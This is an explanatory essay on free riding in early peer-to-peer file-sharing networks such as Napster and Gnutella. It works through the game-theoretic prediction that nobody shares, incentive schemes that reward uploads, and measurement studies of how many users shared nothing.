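# Sharing Without Incentives and the Nash Prediction of Collapse

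## What is an incentive-free sharing system, and in what sense is it a commons?

An incentive-free sharing system neither rewards contributors nor penalises or excludes people who contribute nothing. The best-known examples are the file-sharing networks of the years around 2000, such as Napster, Gnutella and Kazaa, on which users copied music from one another's computers free of charge. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, predicts that such a system will collapse. *Incentives for Sharing in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2001), by Golle, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, modelled Napster and found a single equilibrium, in which no user offers any files. Yet the paper also noted that songs were "plentiful and actively traded on Napster".

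Napster ran from May 1999 to July 2001 and attracted tens of millions of users. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people kept sharing despite the Nash prediction of collapse. Users may care about others or enjoy giving (altruism), they may help because others help (reciprocity), or they may make mistakes or never get around to deciding whether to share (bounded rationality). To judge these explanations, it helps to know what users did, what burden it placed on them, and what kind of shared resource they maintained.

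### How the early networks worked

All three networks were peer-to-peer, meaning that users kept the files on their own computers and sent them directly to one another. Sharing here means making one's files or upload capacity available to others, at some disadvantage to oneself.

*A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in the record companies' suit against the firm, describes in detail how Napster worked. A new user installed a free program called MusicShare, registered a name and password, and could then place music files in a "user library" folder. At each login, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of the files currently available. When a user searched, a server compared the search words with the file names in the directory and returned a list. When the user picked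 a song, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that held it, and the two computers transferred the file directly. Napster's servers stored only the index, while the music stayed on users' hard disks and dropped out of the directory when its owner logged off.

Gnutella had no central index. As Saroiu, Gummadi and Gribble describe in *A Measurement Study of Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Systems*, each computer kept connections to a few neighbours and sent its search to all of them. Each neighbour checked its own files, replied if it had a match, and passed the search on to its own neighbours either way. A counter in the message fell by one at every step so that the search would eventually stop.

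Kazaa used a third design, FastTrack, which fell between the two. Grokster, a program at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), ran on the same network. The software made some users' computers "supernodes", which held temporary indexes of the files on the computers connected to them and answered searches. A copied file went into a sharing folder on the recipient's computer, where other users could fetch it.

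Napster was close to incentive-free, though its default setting favored sharing. It offered others every song a user downloaded unless the user moved the song elsewhere or shut the program down. Golle and colleagues counted this as a modest disincentive to free riding, which means taking from a shared resource without contributing to it. But users who moved their songs could still download as freely as before, whereas some earlier dial-up bulletin boards required an upload before they allowed a download.

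### What sharing cost a user

Golle and colleagues included two burdens of sharing in their model, disk space and bandwidth. Disk space often mattered less than bandwidth, because a song the user wanted to keep took up the same room whether or not others could copy it. Saroiu and colleagues, who probed Napster and Gnutella in May 2001, found that a typical music file took up 3.7 megabytes and that 22% of the Gnutella users they measured could send data at no more than 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending one song takes up the whole outgoing connection for about five minutes.

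Some Napster users apparently tried to avoid uploading files. Napster asked people for their connection speed at installation and showed the answer to other users choosing where to download from. Of those who reported a slow connection of 64 kilobits a second or less, as many as 30% had a significantly faster one. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that these users had deliberately misreported their speed to discourage uploads. Users who bought a faster connection after installing the program would look the same in the data, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on deliberate misreporting.

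The third cost of sharing was legal liability. The Ninth Circuit held that Napster users who listed copyrighted music for others to copy violated the record companies' distribution right, and that those who downloaded it violated the reproduction right. A free rider was therefore already breaking the law, and sharing added a second infringement. *The Economics of Peer-to-Peer* (Bourdeau de Fontenay, Bourdeau de Fontenay and Pupillo, 2008) reports that the number of FastTrack users fell from a peak in October 2003, and that OECD analysts attributed the fall mainly to the growing number of lawsuits against users, along with the rise of paid services such as iTunes. Those figures count everyone on the network, so they cannot show how many users stayed but stopped sharing.

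### Hardin's pasture

Writers on file sharing often borrow the image of a shared pasture from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth and used the pasture as an illustration. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, also titled *Tragedy of the Commons*, he traced the idea to the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?"

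Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from it, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so his own part is "only a fraction of −1". He gains overall, so he adds the animal. The same reasoning applies to the next animal and to every other herdsman, and they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin allowed that the arrangement might work for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the herds below what the land could support.

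Suppose four herdsmen share a pasture, and each cow is worth 40 dollars a year to its owner, minus one dollar for every cow on the land. If each man keeps five cows, there are 20 in all, each cow is worth 20 dollars, and each man earns 100 dollars. No other total earns the group as much. If one man adds a sixth cow, every cow's worth drops to 19 dollars, and he earns 114 dollars, a gain of 14. The other three lose five dollars each, or 15 together. He therefore has an incentive to add the cow, even though it leaves the group a dollar poorer.

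The others can do the same calculation. They stop adding cows when each man has eight, 32 in all. A cow is then worth only eight dollars, and each man earns 64 dollars. A man who added a ninth cow or got rid of his eighth would earn 63. Each man has acted sensibly at every step, yet each earns 36 dollars less than at the start.

### Two problems under one name

Pastures and fisheries are common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. A public good, such as a lighthouse beam, is also open to everyone, but one person's use does not diminish it. People take too much from a common-pool resource, whereas too few people pay for a public good because they can enjoy it without paying.

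Hardin also described pollution as the tragedy "in a reverse way", because polluters put harmful things into the commons, whereas herdsmen take good things out. A file library fails when people don't put good things in, and can't fail in either of these ways.

Like a lighthouse beam, a music file isn't used up when someone uses it. In an earlier order in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that after a transfer both users have identical copies and the recipient may start sharing the file too. Unlike grass eaten by a cow, a copied song is still where it was and may now be available in a second place, so taking can enlarge the stock. The other half of the definition, that nobody can be kept out, holds for these networks because their makers left them open. Music files don't have to be shared this way, and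 Golle and colleagues went on to design payment schemes that charged for downloads.

Some of Hardin's problem returns with upload bandwidth. If three people download at once from a user who can send 100 kilobits a second, each waits about fifteen minutes for a song that one person could download in five. Saroiu and colleagues pointed out that home connections usually received data faster than they sent it, so users' combined capacity to download exceeded their combined capacity to upload. Gnutella's searches also used bandwidth, since each one travelled across many other people's connections. Modem users made up about 25% of Napster's population but only 8% of Gnutella's, a difference Saroiu and colleagues attributed partly to this burden and partly to Gnutella's reputation as a network for the technically minded. Unlike an overgrazed field, though, a crowded connection recovers as soon as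 the downloads finish.

The literature has often treated the two problems as one. *Free Riding on Gnutella Revisited* uses "tragedy of the digital commons" for the way large numbers of free riders degrade a network, and congestion also degrades a network, by making service slower or poorer. The philosophers Greco and Floridi argue that an earlier application of Hardin's tragedy to peer-to-peer networks "may not be entirely satisfactory". Bourdeau de Fontenay and colleagues still call file sharing an "unmanaged" commons, but they deny that tragedy follows automatically, citing results from experimental economics.

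### A game with two users

The under-provision problem is easiest to see with two people. Ana and Ben each have a song that the other wants. Each values getting the song at 3 and the bandwidth used to send one at 1. They deal with each other once, and each must decide whether to share without knowing what the other will do.

| | Ben shares | Ben does not share |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana shares** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana −1, Ben 3 |
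| **Ana does not share** | Ana 3, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben shares, Ana gets 2 by sharing and 3 by not sharing. If he doesn't, she gets −1 by sharing and 0 by not sharing. Either way, she is better off by 1, the cost of the upload, if she doesn't share. Not sharing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for a player whatever the others do. It is strictly dominant because it is always better than sharing. A weakly dominant strategy is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. If asking for Ben's song costs nothing, asking is weakly dominant, because Ana gains when he shares and loses nothing when he doesn't.

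A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If Ana and Ben both share, Ana can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by withdrawing her song, so this is not an equilibrium. If neither shares, whoever starts to share alone drops from 0 to −1, so this is an equilibrium. Ana and Ben would both gain by starting to share together, but the definition considers only one player's change at a time. A situation in which each person gains by holding back, although all would be better off if all contributed, is called a social dilemma.

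The herdsmen with eight cows each are also in a Nash equilibrium, but unlike Ana, whose best choice is the same whatever Ben does, they have no dominant strategy. The best number of cows for one herdsman depends on how many the others keep. If the other three kept five each, he would do best with twelve or thirteen.

### Overuse is not yet collapse

A sharing system collapses when nobody shares, so there is nothing to take. Under the pasture model, the failure is less complete. At equilibrium the four herdsmen still earn 64 dollars each, because adding a cow lowers the value of the cows a herdsman already owns, and at some point that loss outweighs the gain from the new one. Hardin predicted ruin because he assumed that each further animal would bring its owner a net gain, however large the herd had grown.

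The model can still lead to ruin under extra assumptions about the number of herdsmen or the soil. With 39 herdsmen instead of four, each keeps a single cow worth one dollar, and nearly all the value of the pasture is lost. The loss would be even greater if the grass could not grow back after heavy grazing. However, users of real commons can also agree on rules, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented.

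Under-provision does not have to be total either. A shopkeeper may light the street outside the shop to attract trade, even though passers-by pay nothing for the light. The street is then partly lit, though less than everyone would like. A file library ends up empty only if, for every user, the burden of sharing even one file outweighs the user's own benefit from sharing it. Golle and colleagues derived an empty Napster from a model that leaves out any satisfaction users take in contributing and gives them all the same preferences. The prediction depends heavily on every user being unwilling to share, because copying does not use up a file and one willing user with a fast connection can supply many others.

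## Why does the game predict that nobody shares?

Ten people use a small file-sharing network. Each decides once, without knowing what the others will do, whether to share a file. Sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of the other nine users by 0.4. Users gain nothing from sharing their own file, because they already have it.

If all ten users share, each gets 0.4 from each of the nine others, or 3.6 in total, and loses 1 by sharing, for a payoff of 2.6. If one user then stops sharing, that user's payoff rises to 3.6, while the other nine fall to 2.2 each. A user who shares alone gets nothing back and has a payoff of −1. If nobody shares, everyone gets 0.

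| Other users who share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from not sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

In every row, the payoff from not sharing is exactly 1 higher than the payoff from sharing. What users receive depends on how many other people share, which their own choice doesn't change, so the two columns differ only by the cost of sharing. Not sharing is therefore strictly dominant, and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody shares. In any other outcome, someone who is sharing would gain 1 by stopping.

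This holds even if users predict one another's choices wrongly. *Dominance*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on game theory, gives the general result that no belief about the other players can make a strictly dominated strategy the best choice. A user who expects nine generous neighbours therefore decides not to share, just like a user who expects none.

The group does badly when nobody shares. Each shared file lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3.6 in total, so the ten users together get 26 if all share and nothing if none do. Even if only four shared, everyone would do better than at the equilibrium, with 0.2 for each sharer and 1.6 for each of the six free riders. But any one of the four could go from 0.2 to 1.2 by stopping.

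Ranganathan, Ripeanu and colleagues, in *Incentive Mechanisms for Large Collaborative Resource Sharing*, built a larger version of this game, in which the cost of sharing depends on how many people share. There are 100 users with one file each, and ten requests arrive in each unit of time, spread evenly over the sharers. With two sharers, each handles five uploads. With 100, each handles a tenth of an upload on average. The burden shrinks fifty-fold but never reaches zero, so Ranganathan and colleagues find that free riding pays more at every level of sharing and that nobody contributes at equilibrium. (They make the benefit of the library grow with the logarithm of its size, which puts the value of an empty library at minus infinity. They note that other increasing functions would do, and one that starts from zero removes that oddity.)

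### The model of Napster

The model that Golle and colleagues applied to Napster covers a single period, such as a month. Each user chooses how much to share (nothing, a moderate amount or a heavy amount) and how much to try to download, also at one of three levels, which makes nine possible strategies.

Six things affect a user's utility, which is the total value of an outcome to that user, measured in dollars:

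- Amount downloaded (AD): users are happier the more they download.
- Network variety (NV): users like having more files to choose from.
- Altruism (AL): some users get satisfaction from contributing.
- Disk space (DS): storing files for others takes up room.
- Bandwidth (BW): sending files to others takes up the user's connection.
- Financial transfer (FT): users may have to pay the network, or may receive money from it.

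The utility of a user is then

U = f(AD) + f(NV) + f(AL) − f(DS) − f(BW) − FT

where each f stands for a separate function that turns its quantity into dollars for that user. The three benefits start at zero and rise with their quantities. Adding everything up in dollars also makes users risk-neutral, so that an even chance of gaining two dollars is worth exactly one dollar to them.

Napster neither charged nor paid its users, so FT is zero. In their first analysis, Golle and colleagues also leave out altruism and give every user the same functions. They then suppose that all users but one share nothing and try to download heavily. If the remaining user shares, the files take up disk space and other people's requests take up bandwidth, with no benefit in return, so the user shares nothing. Because nobody else is sharing files, the user gets zero from any level of downloading, and heavy downloading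 is as good as any other choice. No user can gain by changing strategy alone, so the outcome in which everyone shares nothing and tries to download heavily is a Nash equilibrium.

If some of the others do share, the user gains from downloading heavily but still has no reason to share, because sharing uses disk space and bandwidth and gives the user nothing in return. Sharing nothing and downloading as much as possible is therefore a best choice whatever the others do. As in the ten-user game, all users would prefer that everyone share, since there would be a greater variety of files.

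The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the files a user shares must not add to the variety that the same user enjoys. If they did, sharing would bring a small private benefit to weigh against its burden. Second, sharing must use up something the user values. Bandwidth is enough, even if disk space is free. Once one user offers songs, the others have a reason to download them, and the sharer loses bandwidth that they could keep by stopping.

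### One equilibrium or many?

Golle and colleagues also say that the equilibrium is unique because it consists of dominant strategies, but this doesn't always follow. An equilibrium in *strictly* dominant strategies must be unique, according to *Dominant Strategies*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. When a strategy is only weakly dominant, another choice may do equally well against what the other players are doing, so there can be other equilibria.

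Sharing nothing is strictly dominant in the Napster model. Heavy downloading is only weakly dominant, because every level of downloading yields nothing on an empty network. When nobody shares, no user can gain by changing strategy, so every combination of attempted download levels is an equilibrium. Each user can attempt any of three levels, so two users have nine equilibria and ten users have 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049.

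The library is empty in every Nash equilibrium, because anyone who shared files would gain by stopping. The paper's claim is therefore right about what users share, which is what matters for collapse, but wrong about how much they try to download.

There is still a good reason to single out the equilibrium that Golle and colleagues describe. MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes a rational player from one who is also cautious, who gives every possible choice by the others at least some small probability. A rational user who is certain that the library is empty has no reason to search it, but a cautious one searches anyway in case somebody has shared something.

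### What happens when uploads pay

In the same paper, Golle and colleagues test how much the prediction depends on the missing incentive. They keep the users as selfish as before and add a small payment. A central server counts each user's downloads and uploads, charges a fixed price for every download (five cents in their example) and credits the same amount for every upload. The payments cancel out across the network, but users who upload more than they download make a profit.

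The price has to lie between what a song is worth to the downloader and what it costs the sender. Suppose a song is worth 20 cents to a downloader and costs 2 cents to send, disk space is free, and heavy use means two songs. If the price is 5 cents and all ten users share two songs and download two, each pays 10 cents, earns 10 cents, gets 40 cents' worth of music and spends 4 cents on bandwidth, and so comes out 36 cents ahead. A user who stops sharing saves the 4 cents but loses the 10 cents of income, and ends up with 30 cents. Without the payments, the same user would have gone from 36 cents to 40 by stopping.

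Users can't choose how many uploads they make, only how many songs they offer. The model therefore has the server match each request at random to a shared song, never one of the requester's own. If the other users download D songs in all and share S, a user who shares s songs can expect to upload

D × s ÷ (S × (n − 2)/(n − 1) + s)

songs, where n is the number of users. The fraction (n − 2)/(n − 1) is there because none of the others can download from themselves. With ten users, nine of whom share two songs and download two, D and S are both 18. Offering no songs brings no uploads, offering one brings about 1.06, and offering two brings exactly 2. Every upload earns more than it costs, so the user offers two.

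The formula also shows why an empty library is no longer an equilibrium. If nobody is sharing and the other nine users each try to download two songs, a user who offers two songs gets all 18 requests. At five cents each, the requests bring in 90 cents, and the bandwidth costs 36 cents. The lone sharer, who did worst in the original game, now gains 54 cents by sharing.

Golle and colleagues conclude that full sharing with heavy downloading is now the unique equilibrium, and that it is strict, meaning that any user who departed from it would lose. They require the total value of a user's downloads to exceed their total price, and the total cost of sharing to be less than the total reward. These conditions are too weak. At 5 cents a song, someone who values a first song at 50 cents and a second at 1 cent meets the first condition but won't buy the second song. The conditions have to hold for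 each extra song, and by some margin. In the shorter conference version, Golle and colleagues deal with part of this problem by assuming that costs don't rise faster than the amount shared.

The uniqueness claim needs another repair, because a network on which nobody shares or tries to download is also an equilibrium. A user who began to share would get no requests and earn nothing, and a user who began to search would find nothing. The proof misses this equilibrium because it treats heavy downloading as dominant in every situation, although on an empty network it is no better than doing nothing. The equilibrium is fragile, since once a single user tries to download something, somebody else can make money by offering it. Among cautious users, who always try to download, full sharing is the only equilibrium left.

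The payment has to depend on what users contribute. Golle and colleagues point out that a flat membership fee doesn't reduce free riding, since sharers and free riders pay the same. It also helps if the reward keeps its value when nobody else shares. In a second scheme, users earn points for the files they offer, spend points on downloads and can't turn points back into money. Full sharing is an equilibrium, but so is no sharing, because when nobody else shares, points buy nothing, and anyone who offered files would have to serve everyone's requests for no useful reward.

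Loginova, Lu and Wang (2008), in *Incentive Schemes in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found the same weakness in schemes that rank users by what they share. Under one scheme, users serve only people ranked at least as high as themselves. Under the other, they serve everybody but put higher ranks first. Nobody sharing remains an equilibrium in both, because a high rank gets a user nothing if nobody else shares.

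Rewarding contributors with better service can sustain sharing if enough people already contribute. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Incentives in P2P Systems*, Buragohain, Agrawal and Suri modelled users whose requests are more likely to succeed the more they contribute, with probability d/(1 + d) for a contribution of d. In the two-user version, each unit a user contributes lowers that user's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by b if the other's request succeeds. If b is below 4, neither user finds it worthwhile to contribute. If b is 4.5, there are two equilibria with sharing, one where both contribute 0.5 and one where both contribute 2. When the users take turns adjusting to each other, their contributions settle at 2 if they start above 0.5 and fall to zero if they start below it. If requests always succeeded, whatever the requester had contributed, both users would contribute nothing.

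### What the prediction rests on

Some features of these models aren't needed to predict an empty library. Users can have different tastes, for example, as long as each would lose by sharing. The prediction does depend on five other assumptions, and dropping any one of them can make it fail in the ten-user game.

- *Users care only about their own payoffs.* One user's sharing gives the others 3.6 in total and costs 1, so a user who counted other people's gains at 28% of his or her own would share. Golle and colleagues show that users who get enough satisfaction from contributing will share heavily whatever others do.

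- *The game happens once.* Users who expect to meet again can make their sharing depend on what others did before. According to Jackson and colleagues, a fixed number of repetitions doesn't change the choice of perfectly rational players, but they may cooperate if the repetitions are endless or their number is uncertain.

- *Sharing always costs something.* The size of the cost doesn't matter to the prediction. If sharing cost 0.01 instead of 1, full sharing would pay 3.59 and free riding among nine sharers would pay 3.60, and the only equilibrium would still be the empty library. If sharing cost exactly nothing, users would be indifferent, and all 1,024 possible patterns of sharing among the ten would be equilibria, including the one in which everybody shares. This makes the prediction least convincing where the cost is tiny, and Golle and colleagues themselves thought that contributing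 to Napster cost users very little.

- *Sharers gain nothing by sharing.* If sharing a file also brought its owner a benefit of more than 1, such as faster downloads, everyone would share. Jian and MacKie-Mason (2008), in *Why Share in Peer-to-Peer Networks?*, worked through a model with a benefit of this kind, in which sharing becomes dominant for every user once the benefit exceeds the cost.

- *Nobody makes mistakes.* The prediction requires that every single user works out the best choice and acts on it. Suppose that a network has 1,000 users and that each has a 1% chance of sharing by oversight, perhaps because he or she never changed a default setting. About ten people will then be sharing at any time, and the chance that nobody is sharing is about 1 in 23,000.

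## How much free riding did file-sharing networks show?

File-sharing networks always had files to download, contrary to the model's prediction, although by some counts most users shared nothing. Estimates of free riding on Gnutella made between 2000 and 2005 ranged from 15% to 85%. Gnutella was easier to study than its rivals because its protocol was open, so a researcher could join with a modified program and record what other computers announced about themselves. Each team saw only part of the network, and a different part from the other teams.

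### One day in August 2000

*Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) reported a count of free riders that other researchers were still using years later. Adar and Huberman modified a Gnutella program called Furi to log the messages it received. They ran it for 24 hours over an August weekend and reconnected it at different points in the network to widen the sample.

Adar and Huberman logged two kinds of message. A "pong" is a computer's reply when another computer checks whether it is connected, and it includes the number of files the computer shares. A query response is a computer's reply to a search that matches one of its files. The log covered 35,352 computers. Adar and Huberman left out 2,017 that reached the internet through a device that can give several machines the same address, because they couldn't tell such machines apart. The remaining 33,335 computers shared 3,100,464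 files in total.

Of these computers, 22,084 (66%) shared no files, and 73% shared ten or fewer. Adar and Huberman often gave the first figure as almost 70%, to allow for downloads that fail when both computers are behind address-sharing devices. In a weekday sample of just over 300 computers, 72% shared no files.

A small share of the computers offered most of the files. The top 1%, or 333 computers, offered 37% of the total, about 3,400 files each, compared with an average of 93 across the whole sample. The top 5% offered 70% and the top 20% offered 98%.

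Adar and Huberman also examined whether the shared files were useful to other people. Users of dial-up bulletin boards had met the upload requirement with bad artwork and randomly generated text, and Gnutella users could likewise share files that nobody wanted. Of the 11,585 computers that shared files, 7,349, or 63%, never answered a search during the study. The top 1% of the sharing computers, about 116 machines, sent 47% of all the answers. The number of files a computer offered barely predicted how many searches it would answer. The busiest computer offered 695 files and answered 3,436 searches, while the next busiest offered 956 files and answered 1,474.

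The 63% figure is probably too high. A query response travels back only along the path the search took, so the modified program logged just the responses that happened to pass through it. It logged 87,668, an average of about four per sharing computer once the top 1% are excluded. Many machines that answered a few searches elsewhere in the network would have appeared to answer none. Adar and Huberman also didn't know how long each computer had stayed online, and they assumed the differences would average out in a large sample.

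They also concluded that free riders were spread evenly across internet domains, such as aol.com (mostly modem users) and rr.com (cable users), and that connection speed therefore made little difference. They based this on a close fit between the number of computers in a domain and the number of files it offered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because domains ranged from one computer to 2,951, and a large domain would offer far more files than a small one even if its users shared only half as many files each.

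*Sharing and hoarding*, an article in the German online magazine Telepolis, called the data important but the conclusions drawn from them questionable. Adar and Huberman had warned that file-sharing systems might collapse "if this trend continues", but their main data came from a single day, which can't show a trend. They suggested studying how free riding changes over time.

### What the counts leave out

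The Gnutella counts measured whether users contributed files but not whether they took any. A search on Gnutella didn't carry its sender's address, so Adar and Huberman couldn't tell who was downloading. They described two extremes. People with large collections might have built them by downloading, in which case the heaviest takers were also the heaviest sharers, or people without files might have downloaded the most, in which case free riding was rampant. They assumed that the truth lay in between. Someone who installed the program, looked around and left would count as a free rider on their measure without having taken anything.

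By 2002, Gnutella had two tiers, which made searches easier to trace. Computers with fast connections could act as "ultrapeers", which served ordinary computers, or "leaves", as supernodes did on Kazaa. Asvanund, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Interest-Based Self-Organizing Peer-to-Peer Networks*, ran a modified program as an ultrapeer from August 31 to September 29, 2002, and recorded the files and searches of 10,533 computers. Of these, 4,726 (45%) shared nothing.

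In the same study, 6,075 computers, or 58%, made no searches. At least 268 of these must also have been among the 4,726 computers that shared nothing, and all 4,726 could have been. Some people recorded as sharing nothing were therefore not taking anything either, at least on that visit. The average visit lasted about 47 minutes, so a user who didn't search on one visit may well have searched on another.

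Saroiu and colleagues observed transfers in progress on Napster. Users who reported 56-kilobit modems made up 15% of the users they found but accounted for 24% of the downloads under way, while cable-modem users made up 32% of the users and did 46% of the uploading. They took the download figures as a sign that people with slow connections tend to free ride, but slow downloads last longer, so a snapshot catches more of them. The 56-kilobit users also shared about as many files as their numbers would suggest. The uploading figures are easier to explain, since people picked fast computers to download songs from.

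### Counts from 2001 to 2005

In May 2001, nine months after Adar and Huberman's weekend study, Saroiu and colleagues surveyed Gnutella for eight days with a crawler, a program that contacts known computers, learns of others from their replies and then contacts those. Each crawl took about two minutes and found 8,000 to 10,000 computers, which they estimated to be 25% to 50% or more of those connected at the time. The crawls found a total of 1,239,487 computers. Up to 25% shared no files, and about 75% shared 100 or fewer. The 7% that shared more than 1,000 files offered more than all the others combined.

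That rate of free riding is much lower than 66%, although both teams read the number of files from pongs. Users may have changed in nine months, or the two methods may have picked up different kinds of user, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Pongs are also self-reported, and some are wrong. Saroiu and colleagues found one machine that reported sharing no files but 730 megabytes of data.

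The study has no comparable figure for Napster because its crawler found users there by searching for popular artists, so it missed anyone who shared nothing. Among the users it did find, 40% to 60% supplied only 5% to 20% of the files.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Network Externalities in Peer-to-Peer Music-Sharing Networks*, Asvanund, Clay and colleagues (2002) looked for free riding indirectly, by counting copies of songs. Every 18 hours from December 2000 to April 2001, they counted the copies of 170 songs on six OpenNap networks, which independent programmers had built by copying Napster's protocol. OpenNap, like Napster, shared a downloaded song unless the user prevented it. If everyone left that setting alone, the number of copies per user should have stayed about the same as a network grew. Instead, each additional user added fewer copies than the one before. More free riding in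 larger networks would produce this pattern, but so would newcomers with different tastes in music. Asvanund and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

Two later estimates of free riding on Gnutella differ widely. Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee, in *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems*, report that a one-week study in 2004 found that 85% of users were free riders. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie, in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, estimate from a June 2005 crawl that 15% of users shared nothing. They also cite a figure of 68% for eDonkey, another large file-sharing network, from a three-day study of 12,000 users in 2003.

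| Source | Network and date | How the team found computers | Shared no files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adar and Huberman | Gnutella, August 2000 | Logged passing messages for a day | 66% |
| Saroiu and colleagues | Gnutella, May 2001 | Repeated two-minute crawls | Up to 25% |
| Asvanund and colleagues | Gnutella, September 2002 | Logged users from an ultrapeer for a month | 45% |
| Study cited by Zhao and colleagues | eDonkey, 2003 | Collected data from 12,000 users over three days | 68% |
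| Study cited by Hughes and colleagues | Gnutella, 2004 | Logged messages from an ultrapeer for a week | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gnutella, June 2005 | Crawled the whole network, then asked each computer for its files | 15% |

Zhao and colleagues describe a steady fall in free riding on Gnutella, from 66% to 25% to 15%. Adding the 2002 and 2004 figures makes the sequence 66%, 25%, 45%, 85%, 15%, which is not a steady fall. The two lowest figures come from crawls, and the three highest come from the Gnutella teams that listened from inside the network. Five studies are too few to prove that the method made the difference, but they are reason to look closely at how the last two teams chose their computers.

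### Why 85% and 15%?

The two figures are often compared as if they described the same year, because *Free Riding on Gnutella Revisited*, which revisited Adar and Huberman's count, came out in 2005. Hughes and colleagues date its data to 2004, so the measurements were about six to eighteen months apart. Gnutella grew quickly in that time. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of people online at once had tripled in a year, to around two million. But growth alone can't explain the gap. Even if 85% of the original users had gone on sharing nothing and every newcomer had shared, the free-riding rate would have fallen only to 28%, nearly twice what Zhao and colleagues found.

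The teams also observed the network from different positions. To get the 85% figure, Hughes and colleagues ran a monitoring program that joined Gnutella as an ultrapeer, logged the messages it had to pass on, and periodically reconnected to reach different users. Firewalls block incoming connections, but a leaf makes an outgoing connection to its ultrapeer, so a firewall doesn't hide it from this method. However, one ultrapeer can log traffic only from the part of the network around it, even if it reconnects elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring gathers less data than a crawl.

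Zhao and colleagues used a crawler that first listed every computer on the network and its connections, which took less than fifteen minutes. It then used Gnutella's Browse-Host feature to request a list of each computer's shared files, which took about five and a half hours. Finally, it listed the network again to see which computers were still connected.

On June 13, 2005, the first step found 2,214,416 ultrapeers and leaves, but the crawler contacted only 410,512 of them, or 18.5%. It reached 59% of the ultrapeers and 13% of the leaves. Some of the others had already disconnected, as about half of all leaves do within five hours. Others were behind firewalls, as were around 70% of leaves according to independent statistics. Firewalls seem to have been the larger obstacle, since the crawler had contacted only 18% even of the leaves that were still online when it listed the network again.

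The 15% figure is an estimate for the whole network. About 14% of the computers that the crawler contacted shared nothing, with rates of 12% for ultrapeers and 15.5% for leaves. The published total of 15.06% weights these two rates by the number of ultrapeers and leaves on the whole network, because the crawler reached a disproportionate number of ultrapeers. This estimate assumes that the leaves the crawler couldn't reach behaved like the ones it could.

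Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from under 3%, if every computer the crawler missed was sharing files, to 84%, if none of them were. Another 4% of the contacted computers kept their file lists private, and counting those as free riders too raises the maximum to 85%. The crawl is therefore barely consistent with the 2004 figure, and only if almost none of the missed computers shared anything. A true rate of 50% would require 58% of the missed computers to be free riders, about four times the rate among those contacted.

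In 2000, users whose computers were hard to reach, such as those behind firewalls, were apparently not much more likely to free ride than others. The best evidence comes from Adar and Huberman, who checked the address-sharing machines they had removed from their sample. Of these, 68.7% shared nothing, against 66% of the rest. A computer behind a firewall could still upload, because Gnutella had a "push" message requesting that it open the connection itself.

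By 2005, though, firewalls were far more common. Two firewalled computers couldn't exchange files, so if 70% of leaves had firewalls, more than a third of all possible pairs were ruled out. Users whose uploads often failed may have had less reason to share. People who had configured their firewalls to let others in may also have been unusually keen sharers, in which case the contacted leaves would share more than the rest. Neither team tested these ideas.

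Early departures don't seem to have made the crawler miss many free riders. Among the leaves that Zhao and colleagues did contact, 16.3% of those that stayed online shared nothing, compared with 13.9% of those that soon left. If the crawler missed mainly people on short visits, it should have slightly overestimated free riding.

Listening to passing messages could have inflated the 2004 figure of 85%. A program that counts a computer as a free rider whenever it detects no search replies from that computer will misclassify many people who share files. By that standard, Adar and Huberman's data would have given about 87% in 2000 instead of 66%. But Hughes and colleagues compare the 85% directly with the 66%, which suggests that they also counted computers with no files to share. If so, this error doesn't apply.

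Hughes and colleagues report the suggestion that free riding had risen because copyright prosecutions had increased. Zhao and colleagues speculated that it had fallen because home connections had become faster and Gnutella software companies had encouraged their users to share. Both explanations are conjecture, and each team's figure contradicts the trend the other was explaining.

It is more certain that the two teams measured at different times and sampled different sets of users, and that the crawl missed more than four-fifths of the network. The two figures therefore don't measure the same quantity, but these facts don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. The 15% is a good measure of the users the crawler could contact, but it is probably too low for the network as a whole. The 85% may be accurate for the users one ultrapeer encountered in one week, but there is little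 reason to extend it to everyone, especially since another ultrapeer had recorded 45% two years earlier.

### How unequal were the contributions?

The studies agree much more closely on how unevenly sharers contributed than on how many users shared nothing. In the 2004 data, the top 1% of computers supplied almost half of what the network served, close to the 47% of search answers that Adar and Huberman found for their top 1%, though the two teams' estimates of free riding differed by 19 points. In June 2005, when free riding was apparently at its lowest, Zhao and colleagues found that most sharers offered less than 100 megabytes while a few offered 50 to 100 gigabytes. Free riding therefore explains only part of the inequality. If every free rider had left Gnutella in August 2000, the top 333 computers would still have supplied 37% of the files.

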